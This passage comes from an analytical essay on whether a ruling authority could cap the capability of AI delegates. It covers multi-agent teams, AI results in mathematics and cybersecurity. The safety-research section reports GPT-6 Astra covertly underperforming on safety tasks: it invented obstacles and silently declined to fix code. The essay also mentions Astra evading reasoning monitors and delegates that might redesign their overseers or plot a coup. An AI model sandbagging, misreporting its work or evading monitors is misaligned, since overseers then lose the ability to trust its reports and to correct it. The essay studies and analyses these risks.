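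average squared error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance / *N*,

where the bias is the error that all the copies share and the variance measures how much their guesses scatter around it. Suppose a ministry's delegates overestimate the harvest by 10 million tonnes on average, with a random scatter of 5 million. A single delegate has a squared error of 100 + 25 = 125. Twenty-five delegates reduce this to 100 + 1 = 101, and a million of them can't get it below 100.

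Fortuna and Bertalanič found that current small models behave close to this way. They asked questions that call for a rough numerical estimate and counted an answer as right if it was within a factor of ten. A single copy was right 31.6% of the time, and the average of 30 copies was right 33.4% of the time. Shared bias made up about 87% of the squared error, so averaging even infinitely many copies could have removed only about 13% of it. At least one of the 30 copies was right on 57.3% of the questions, but averaging doesn't identify which one. Some of the reference answers were implausible, but the pattern was the same after the researchers removed them.

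Variety helped much more than numbers here. A team of five models from different developers had 26% less error than its average member and was more accurate than its best member. That advantage did not carry over to questions with one correct answer. When Fortuna and Bertalanič picked the best combination of five models for such questions and let them vote, the team scored 83.2%, while its strongest member alone scored 86.8%. Several modest models of different designs may therefore be a good substitute for one better forecaster, but the better solver is preferable when an authority needs a hard problem solved.

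### Whether a team makes use of its best member

A ruler who exempts one delegate from the cap might hope to get more use out of its ability by having it advise a team of capped colleagues without putting it in charge. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) studied roughly this kind of team in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. Four AI agents discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. In one exercise, they ranked 15 items by usefulness to survivors of a yacht fire, and only one agent had received the reasoning of real experts.

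The team's ranking had 56% more error than the informed agent's own, and 59% more when the team was told which member was the expert. In the transcripts, the other agents tended to propose a position halfway between the expert's view and their own, and teams did worse when the expert compromised. The problem grew as team size increased from two to four to eight. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that human groups usually match their best member once they know who it is.

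The agents' tendency to compromise also offers some protection against sabotage. When the researchers told one agent to sabotage the ranking, the result barely got worse. A ruler who fears betrayal might accept a committee that reduces the influence of both traitors and experts, at least for routine decisions.

The same study's results on academic tests are less bad for teams than its largest reported shortfall, 41.1%, suggests. That figure comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions in many subjects, where the team scored 28% and its best single member 29%. The team's score was 41.1% below the 47.5% it would have had if it had always adopted a correct answer when any member had one. When the researchers told the team which member was strongest on each question, it reached 36%. The yacht exercise used two small, old models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and newer ones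 may defer to experts more readily.

### Work with many steps

Repetition helps much less when every step has to go right. The delegate would have to get each step right 99.95% of the time, instead of 99%, to raise the 100-step tuberculosis programme's chance of success from 37% to 95%.

If the authority can judge only the finished product, it has to repeat the whole project. A 100-step project needs seven attempts for a 95% chance that at least one works, and a 1,000-step project needs about 69,000. But if the authority can check every step and have the delegate redo any that fail, a single retry raises the chance of success per step to 99.99%, and the 1,000-step project succeeds 90% of the time.

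For work like this, a delegate's consistency matters more than its best performance, but most AI benchmarks measure something closer to best performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency with 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers gave them to 18 models several times.

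The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on every variant in a family. Among a dozen representative models, the least consistent passed this stricter test on only 18.6% of families. Nearly all of the dozen's failures were on families where the model sometimes succeeded. A model this inconsistent may be a poor choice for a task with a hundred steps, even if it can do the job.

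The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one leading model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail at everyday work. It also shows that extra time helps with some errors much more than others. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped far less with perception than with text. If a delegate misreads a dial at the first step, it can keep reasoning from the wrong number however much time it has.

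### Dividing one job among many

An authority could also break a large job into parts and give each to a different delegate. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this in 260 configurations on six sets of tasks. They compared single agents with four kinds of team, giving teams and single agents equal computing budgets. Team members worked separately, under a coordinator, in open discussion, or under a coordinator with some discussion.

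On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied enormously. In financial analysis, a team under a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could read a company's filings while another followed the news and a third studied its operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings.

In a planning game based on Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft, although looking up the recipe took one step and everyone could already see the inventory. The agents used up their budget on messages. Teams also tended to do worse wherever a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because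 there was less to gain and the agents still had to spend effort on coordination.

In the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to the results, more capable AI models did significantly better, while the number of agents had no significant effect by itself. This is some evidence against replacing ability with numbers. But the teams had at most four members and shared a fixed budget, whereas an authority could give each of a thousand delegates a full budget of its own, so the experiment is much better evidence about which work can be divided than about what a very large workforce could do.

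*AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Two agents searched the web for the same obscure fact, each with its own full budget. A separate small model took notes on what each agent had established, tried or ruled out, and either agent could ask for details of the other's work. With the model DeepSeek-v4-Flash, this setup reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 56.2% for a single agent and 59.0% for an ordinary team in which a planner handed out the searches.

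Two DeepSeek agents that shared notes also beat a stronger model, Kimi-K2.5, working alone. Kimi-K2.5 had scored 60.6%, more than a single DeepSeek agent but well below the pair. The comparison is rough, because the Kimi figure comes from an earlier publication and Hu and colleagues used a sample of 200 questions. Still, it is the clearest case among these experiments of extra agents making up for lower ability. Searching suits the method well, because when one agent reports a dead end, the other can avoid it.

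If shared notes let capped delegates do the work of a more capable one, they might also let the delegates plan a coup that none of them could plan alone. The authority could read these notes, unlike the private reasoning of a single system, but only as long as the delegates used the official channel.

### What falls between the parts

A divided job can also go wrong in ways that testing each delegate separately would not reveal. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave twelve tasks to single agents and to organisations built from the same model. Ten were consulting jobs based on real cases in which American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations wrote plans that scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than the single agents' plans.

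Part of the difference was that single agents refused to help more often. When one agent in an organisation refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. But even after the researchers removed the refusals, the ethics gap was still 2.27 points on a seven-point scale, down from 2.92. Agents working on a narrow part of the problem tended to lose sight of the constraints on the whole problem. This is discouraging for a ruler who hopes that loyal delegates will restrain a disloyal scheme, because delegates who object can do very little if the others can ignore them.

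In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers looked for the cause. They asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching the required 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would have cost at least $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the experiment measured which one the agents would sacrifice.

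With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a manager and eight coders wrote the program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. The first task's results might suggest that capped delegates make safer teams, but the second task's results do not support that idea.

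In the sepsis task, the teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but for much less of it in the news task. Each coder had finished its own module, and nobody was responsible for the patients. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined written safety requirements with a coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it.

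The coder in charge was the same model as the others, so the remedy required giving it more authority but no more ability. A ruler could therefore apply the remedy without raising the cap on ability. But the ruler would have to give some delegates power over a whole system, which would undo the precaution if the ruler had divided the work to keep any delegate from controlling everything.

### Which jobs make a cap expensive

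Rare success and unreliable checking are far worse together than either is alone. Suppose the authority's test always accepts a correct solution but also wrongly accepts 1% of failures. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the test will accept about 3 correct solutions and 1.5 wrong ones in 149 attempts, so two-thirds of the accepted solutions are correct. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance, getting about 3 correct solutions takes 30,000 attempts, and the test will also accept about 300 wrong ones, so only 1% of the accepted solutions are correct.

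In that situation, an authority could gain more from a better test than from more delegates. If the test wrongly accepted only 0.001% of failures, it would accept 3 correct solutions and 0.3 false ones from the 30,000 attempts, so about 91% of accepted solutions would be correct. Investing in testing can therefore make a cap easier to keep, provided that capped delegates sometimes succeed and that success can be tested.

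Work that can't be divided is more expensive to delegate, because each delegate has to understand all of it. Having more subordinates is also a poor substitute for having a more capable one on a job like planning the world's energy supply for the next fifty years. The plan has to fit together, so a thousand planners would produce a thousand plans rather than one better plan. More time helps a planner that can find its own mistakes, but only up to the limit of what it can understand. Good plans may also be rare, and nobody will know for decades whether the authority picked one.

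## Whether scientific research and self-improvement need the strongest systems

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence on whether research needs the most capable AI systems, because AI solved hundreds of open problems in 2026 and a computer can check many of the proofs. Unreleased models found most of the best-known results. There is much less evidence on whether weaker models would have failed, which a ruler considering a cap on AI capability needs to know.

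### How AI found the results of autumn 2026

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on it, running on a model not available to the public. OpenAI called that model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

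A month later OpenAI released hundreds more results from an internal model, this time without the 10,000 agents. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* that the company tried the model on about 4,000 open problems. It solved roughly 10% of them, including the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Each solution took about three hours of computing.

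The 3-SAT problem asks whether a set of logical conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can all be true at once. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve the problem must grow exponentially with the number of variables. On 16 October an internal OpenAI model and an internal Claude model separately disproved the hypothesis by finding faster methods. Their proofs were almost identical, according to Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Anthropic reported that Claude had found the core algorithm without human input. OpenAI verified its own proof the next day in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step (Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*).

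In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how far quantum computers can outdo ordinary ones. The Quantum Insider reported that the startup's research system ran on a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had worked on it with Claude for six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. He chose the approach, and near the end Claude went beyond his expertise (NDTV's *Anthropic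 Mathematician Claims AI Helped Solve 167-Year-Old Math Puzzle*). His announcement did not say which version of Claude he used (International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*), so the year's most famous result is not clear evidence that anyone needed an unreleased model.

### Whether weaker models would have failed

A company that wants to solve a famous problem will use its best model, so the model's success doesn't show that a weaker one would have failed. The best test would be to give an older model the same problem and far more computing power. Nobody appears to have published such a test for any of these results.

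The closest comparison is an informal one that the computer scientist Henry Yuen describes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. In 2016 he proved a weaker version of a theorem about quantum games and left the full version open. He later tried GPT-5.5 on the full version and made little progress. About a month after that, OpenAI's AI produced a proof that began where his paper had stopped. This suggests that the stronger system mattered, but Yuen does not describe a long or expensive search with GPT-5.5, so such a search might also have worked.

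Claude had also failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis when Anthropic asked it to earlier in the year, though the attempt produced a lesser result. In August the company did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A better model could explain the later success, but so could Alpöge's guidance or the extra weeks of work.

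The timing of the 3-SAT proofs may also point to a threshold. Two companies' models solved this decades-old problem on the same day, so models in general may have just become capable enough to solve it. But both companies were already working on closely related problems that month, so they may have tried this one at the same time.

Other cases suggest that weaker systems can do more than headlines imply. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said OpenAI had solved Navier–Stokes by the route that he and Alpöge were already following with Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. They might have solved it later without 10,000 agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* describes how that model, which OpenAI has since surpassed, proved the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture in under an hour with 64 subagents. A problem's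 reputation is therefore a poor guide to the ability needed to solve it. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that experts may avoid a problem once it is known as hard, and he expects more such problems to have easy solutions.

Larger tests on less famous problems allow a fairer comparison. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave several models open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers and required a proof or disproof in Lean. On a sample of 100 conjectures, with a budget of up to $200 each, Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 29% and Claude Fable 5 resolved 44%. The two newest models led the previous generation by only a few percentage points.

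Across these tests, spending ten times as much resolved about ten percentage points more of the conjectures. If that trend continued, Gemini 3.5 Flash would need about 32 times the budget, or $6,300 per conjecture, to match Claude Fable 5. A world government could afford that for work it cared about. But this estimate extrapolates far beyond the budgets Adamczewski tested, and most of the conjectures had probably received little attention from mathematicians.

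A more elaborate search method did not make up for using an older model. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which runs a complex search using a model from February 2026, had resolved 9% of the full set of 492 conjectures. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, resolved 30% with a few basic tools, at a similar cost per success.

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) tried successively stronger models on 200 conjectures chosen at random from recent mathematics papers. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed solutions to 82. The more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then proposed solutions to 26 of the remaining 118, and GPT-6 Astra Pro to 17 of the last 92. The weakest of the three produced about two-thirds of the proposals, at a median cost of about $1 per attempt.

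Many of those solutions were less impressive than they sound. Some "counterexamples" were trivial cases that whoever posed the conjecture had probably meant to exclude, and about one proposal in six failed a review by a fresh copy of the same model. Counterexamples from the last round usually took more ingenuity. The later models saw the earlier attempts, and nobody gave GPT-5.6 Sol a second try, so the experiment can't show how many of the last 17 GPT-5.6 Sol would eventually have solved.

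The gap between models seems to widen as problems get harder. On the easier part of *Soohak* (2026), a set of problems written by mathematicians, the best downloadable model scored 66% and the best closed model 72%. On the harder part, they scored 14% and 30%. A weaker model may also waste extra time. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) found that models working on open problems tend to give up before making substantive progress.

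A ruler who capped AI capability would therefore probably lose little on the many open problems that nobody has tried very hard to solve. The ruler would lose much more on the hardest problems, though the best evidence that these need a frontier model is still a handful of uncontrolled cases.

### Discovery, checking and routine work

Research also includes checking results, explaining them and running experiments, which may need less ability than making discoveries. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the Exponential Time Hypothesis, told AFP that AI now seems likely to do most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain, "until next year, when AI progresses further" (The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*).

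An ordinary program can check a proof written in Lean. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and writing the proof in Lean can be an enormous job. Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

Proofs in ordinary prose are much harder to check than proofs in Lean. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 79% of valid prose proofs but rejected only 73% of invalid ones. Suppose an authority's delegates write 10,000 proofs, of which 100 are valid. A checker with the same error rates would accept 79 valid proofs and more than 2,600 invalid ones, so fewer than 3% of the accepted proofs would be valid. An authority that limits its delegates' capabilities should require proofs in Lean wherever it can.

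Weaker models find more errors when several work together. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a test with 717 known errors in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra found 555, the best downloadable model found about 370, and six downloadable models together found 526. The best of the six found 42 of the 47 serious errors by itself, compared with Astra's 45. Someone would have to sort through six sets of false alarms, but an authority could give that job to more delegates.

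The method of checking can matter as much as the model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a checking tool built around frontier models. In each of eleven OpenAI papers, it found a significant mistake that the company's own reviewers had missed, though the main conclusions survived. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof and three AI reviews then found nothing wrong, but OSVerify later found an error that broke the proof.

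A less capable model can also help people understand a stronger one's work. Aaronson reports that his wife Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, used GPT-6 Astra to understand the internal model's badly written proof. A ruler could therefore exempt one system from the capability limits to make discoveries, and leave much of the checking and explaining to delegates that stay within them.

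Routine improvements to known methods may not need an exempt system either. A Busy Beaver number is the longest that simple computer programs of a given size can run before stopping, and mathematicians compete to find the smallest size for which the standard axioms can't settle that number. Jeffrey Ketchersid used Claude Code agents to lower the record from 393 to 335 within days, and another AI-assisted attempt soon lowered it to 230. A laboratory experiment with a fixed rule for choosing the next test, such as a search for the lowest effective dose, needs even less capability.

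These examples are weak evidence of how a capped delegate would choose experiments in biology or engineering. Good judgement about what to try matters more when each attempt is slow or expensive. A mathematician can discard a bad idea in minutes, but a poorly chosen drug trial may waste years.

### How much judgement is worth in AI research

AI research depends on that judgement too, because computer chips limit how many experiments a laboratory can run. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, therefore treat "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, separately from the coding labour and computing power needed to run them. In its simplest form, the relationship is

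progress = number of experiments × average value of an experiment.

More researchers can run more experiments until the chips run out, while researchers with better judgement choose experiments that succeed more often. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 1,000 experiments a month but only enough researchers to run 500. Doubling the number of researchers would double its progress, but doubling it again would add nothing. If one experiment in a hundred leads to an improvement, running all 1,000 would produce 10 improvements a month. More capable researchers whose experiments succeed three times in a hundred would produce 30 with the same chips.

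Capped delegates could match that by using three times as many chips or taking three times as long. A patient world authority could probably accept the delay. But more time would not help if the important improvement depended on an idea that no capped delegate would think to try.

The mathematical results don't show how often that happens. Alpöge supplied much of the judgement for the Riemann hypothesis by choosing the approach, which suggests that a human centre could direct a system with poor judgement. But Claude found the 3-SAT algorithm without such direction.

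### Why self-improvement is a special case

Unlike drug research, AI research may produce the next generation of delegates or the next version of the central authority. A ruler who gives this work to AI subordinates lets them affect the limit that applies to them.

The danger is greatest under a relative cap, because the delegates' research can raise their own ceiling without anyone breaking the rule. Suppose, as before, that an AI centre scores 100 and keeps its delegates 40 points below it. Delegates at 60 do research that raises the centre's score by a tenth of their own, or 6 points. The centre now scores 106, so the next delegates may score 66 and can raise the centre's score by another 6.6 points. After six rounds, the cap allows delegates to score about 106, more than the centre did at the start.

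Disloyal delegates may not need a coup to take power. A delegate that helps design the next version of the centre could give it different goals, and the new centre would then rule with full legal authority. Delegates can't redesign a centre made up of humans in this way, but they could still build the AI advisers it relies on.

An absolute cap removes much of the reason to do this research, since an authority that will never allow a delegate to score above 60 has no use for a design that scores 80. It might still want cheaper delegates, and an AI centre might want to improve itself, but an authority without rivals could do without both. Self-improvement is easier to give up than medicine because hardly anyone wants more capable AI for its own sake.

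AI companies already measure self-improvement ability separately. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI released the two models together and judged that both met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, but that only Astra met its "High" threshold for self-improvement. A ruler could in principle allow a model like Sol and forbid one like Astra. But OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so anyone who exempted such a model from the limits would find it harder to supervise.

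### Worse work on safety research

An authority that stopped making its delegates more capable would still need research on whether they were loyal. This would include developing better tests and monitors, and building deliberately disloyal models to check that these work. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra did this kind of work badly without saying so.

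In August, OpenAI's researchers first noticed that Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. One project to study sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researchers switched to another model. In another case, Astra decided not to fix some code because the repair might help an experiment in training models to evade monitors, and it did not tell the researchers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

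To measure the effect, OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

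OpenAI then removed different kinds of runs to see what accounted for Astra's six-point gap:

| Runs that OpenAI removed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also those where Astra's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also those where the reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

The newer model was therefore less reliable at this work than the older one, as the loyalty-competence trade-off would predict. But Astra and Sol differ in both training and ability, so comparing them can't show which one made the difference. IT之家 reports that the gap grew from almost nothing to six points during Astra's reinforcement learning. One of the automated graders used in this training sometimes scored covert underperformance above both open refusal and full help. When OpenAI subtracted the changes associated with one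 training dataset from the finished model, the gap disappeared and Astra completed more of the safety work. OpenAI could not identify the exact cause, but these results suggest that a flaw in training explains the gap better than greater ability does.

The study is also only weak evidence that Astra was disloyal in the way a ruler fears. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or hold back safety research as a strategy, though the company could not rule out motives that never appeared in its written reasoning. thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's Marcus Williams, who thinks a simpler explanation is that Astra found the tasks "sketchy" but did not want to refuse openly. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits this explanation.

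A ruler would still have a serious problem, because a delegate that quietly does poor work out of misplaced caution can make a good monitoring method look useless, just as a traitor could. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of these sessions as misaligned. As in Bergemann et al.'s model, Astra's low score did not prove that it couldn't do better.

The matched tasks give an authority a way to catch this without an inspector as capable as the delegate. The authority can disguise the same job as two different projects and compare the scores. But the method works only if the delegate doesn't recognise the test, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being evaluated.

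## Whether security and crisis response need the strongest systems

An authority that caps its delegates' capabilities can accept slower medical research, but it has to meet a cyberattack or a reactor fire with the defenders it already has. How capable those defenders must be depends on who might attack. A country with an equally powerful enemy has to match that enemy's best systems, while a singleton has no such enemy and only has to match what insurgents, stray AI systems or disloyal delegates can use against it.

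The authority knows most about its own delegates. If the cap holds, guards at the same level can match any one delegate that turns against it and outnumber a small group of them. But a research system exempt from the cap would be far more capable than its guards, so exempting research strengthens the case for exempting security too.

A stray system does harm nobody asked it to do. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent this. Closer supervision might have been enough in that case, without more capable guards.

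Insurgents are harder to plan for, because they may use AI that the authority didn't build.

### How closely freely available models follow the best ones

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's permission. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared these models with the best ones that companies offer to the public. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The comparison leaves out unreleased models, so the gap between the best AI systems available for defence and the best open-weight model could be wider.

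Open models are further behind at hacking. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had earlier found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on short exercises, but on attacks with many steps it matched only a model nearly seven months older. Those attacks were run on simulated networks with no active defenders, so they would probably be harder against a guarded network.

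A lag of several months can mean a fairly small difference in results. The testing company Vals had models try to break into simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the goals and an open DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder of two scenarios, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 goals and the DeepSeek model met 21. But an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model, so an insurgent could make at least five attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with OpenAI's model.

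These lags would soon disappear if a ruler stopped improving its guards while outsiders kept improving their own systems. At the current pace, the best open model would match the hacking ability of today's best public models in about half a year. A cap on guards therefore needs a matching limit on everyone else. This is why even supporters of a lasting cap concede that a ruler may need cutting-edge systems to watch others.

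An authority that controlled computing power could enforce such a limit. Today's leading open models come from companies with large computing budgets, and a world government could forbid those companies from training or publishing anything above the limit. Insurgents would then have to train a model in secret, steal one or rely on an old one.

The authority could also restrict the machines that people use to run models. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Tom's Hardware article, describes a Mozilla report in which the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below. Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3, a predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, uses at least 64 chips. If private owners could have only one server each, a stolen copy of a very large model would be much less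 useful to them.

Restricting hardware would not be enough for long if research continued. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match frontier models within a year. The authority would also have to stop people from developing better small models.

It also couldn't recall models that people had already downloaded. AISI warns that users can remove the models' safeguards and pass on copies, and that this is permanent. But an old model doesn't become more capable by itself. A ruler could set the cap well above the best model outside its control, and defensive systems at that level might stay ahead indefinitely if nobody trained a better one.

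Governments today are in a weaker position than a singleton would be. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a joint warning about AI. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. That view is reasonable for five countries that can't stop other countries from publishing models, but a singleton could prevent publication.

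### Weaknesses that others had missed

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had existed for as long as the cryptography. They don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Both companies still brought forward their own move to those standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

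A government that relied on the older cryptography would have been exposed without knowing it. This is the best recent case for letting a security system exceed the cap. But the companies withheld their methods and published no comparison with weaker models, so outsiders cannot tell whether a capped delegate with more time would have found the same weaknesses.

A singleton would lose more by missing such a weakness if someone else could find it. The US National Security Agency reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). The companies argued in a joint statement that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. That argument is strong when other countries are training their own models, but much weaker if one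 authority controls all the large data centres. It would apply again if even one laboratory were hidden from that authority.

Before adopting a new cryptographic system, an authority could also have a highly capable model test it for a few days, and then switch the model off. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The work took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. US officials were still evaluating HAWK and no working system depended on it, so they could reject or repair the design with little disruption.

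Capped delegates could confirm some of these discoveries themselves. Cryptography Engineering (2026) points out that anyone can check a full attack like the one on HAWK by running the code to see whether it recovers the secret keys. It is harder to check a method that only makes an impractical attack somewhat faster, such as the one Mythos Preview found against a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher.

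### Finding flaws and repairing them

Most security work involves mistakes in ordinary software, and stronger models seem to find more of them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. That was more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough, because the two versions contained different code and Mozilla may have searched one harder than the other.

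In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better at this than other models, but he gives no test results. A paper that Mediafax's article also mentions offers some evidence by comparing 13 large American firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese technology firms that did not. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws as a result, but the gain shrank to about 40% when the researchers compared them with 26 large firms outside China. Anthropic chose which firms got access, so even the smaller figure may partly reflect how good their security teams already were.

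Repairs have fallen far behind discoveries. The security company VulnCheck, a critic of Anthropic's programme, reviewed the public ledger of flaws that Anthropic had found in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that 217 flaws were marked as fixed by 2 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) adds that Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to the people who maintain the software. Only about 4% of the reported flaws had a recorded fix. In the previous two months, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes.

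The ledger probably makes repair look slower than it is. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own software and quietly fix. VulnCheck counted 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed.

But Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic agrees that repair is the harder part. Some maintainers have asked the company to send reports more slowly. Many reports are also wrong or unimportant. Of 34 sent to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, he rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor flaws, which left nine to assess. Anthropic is short of people too. By October it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 possible flaws it had found.

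More capable delegates would do little to reduce this backlog if they only found more flaws. Suppose an authority repairs 50 flaws a month and its capped delegates already find 100. A system that finds 1,000 would add another 900 to the list every month. It might help the authority choose the most dangerous 50 to repair, but doubling the number of repairers would let the authority repair all 100 that the capped delegates find.

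A singleton could probably repair its software faster than volunteers do, because it could give the work to thousands of capped delegates and order every office to install the fixes. Companies that control their own code already do better than volunteers. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included over five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

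Slow repair also helps less capable attackers. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. A fix shows where the flaw is, and the model turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. If a ruler used a frontier system to find flaws but left the repairs half finished, insurgents could exploit flaws they might never have found themselves.

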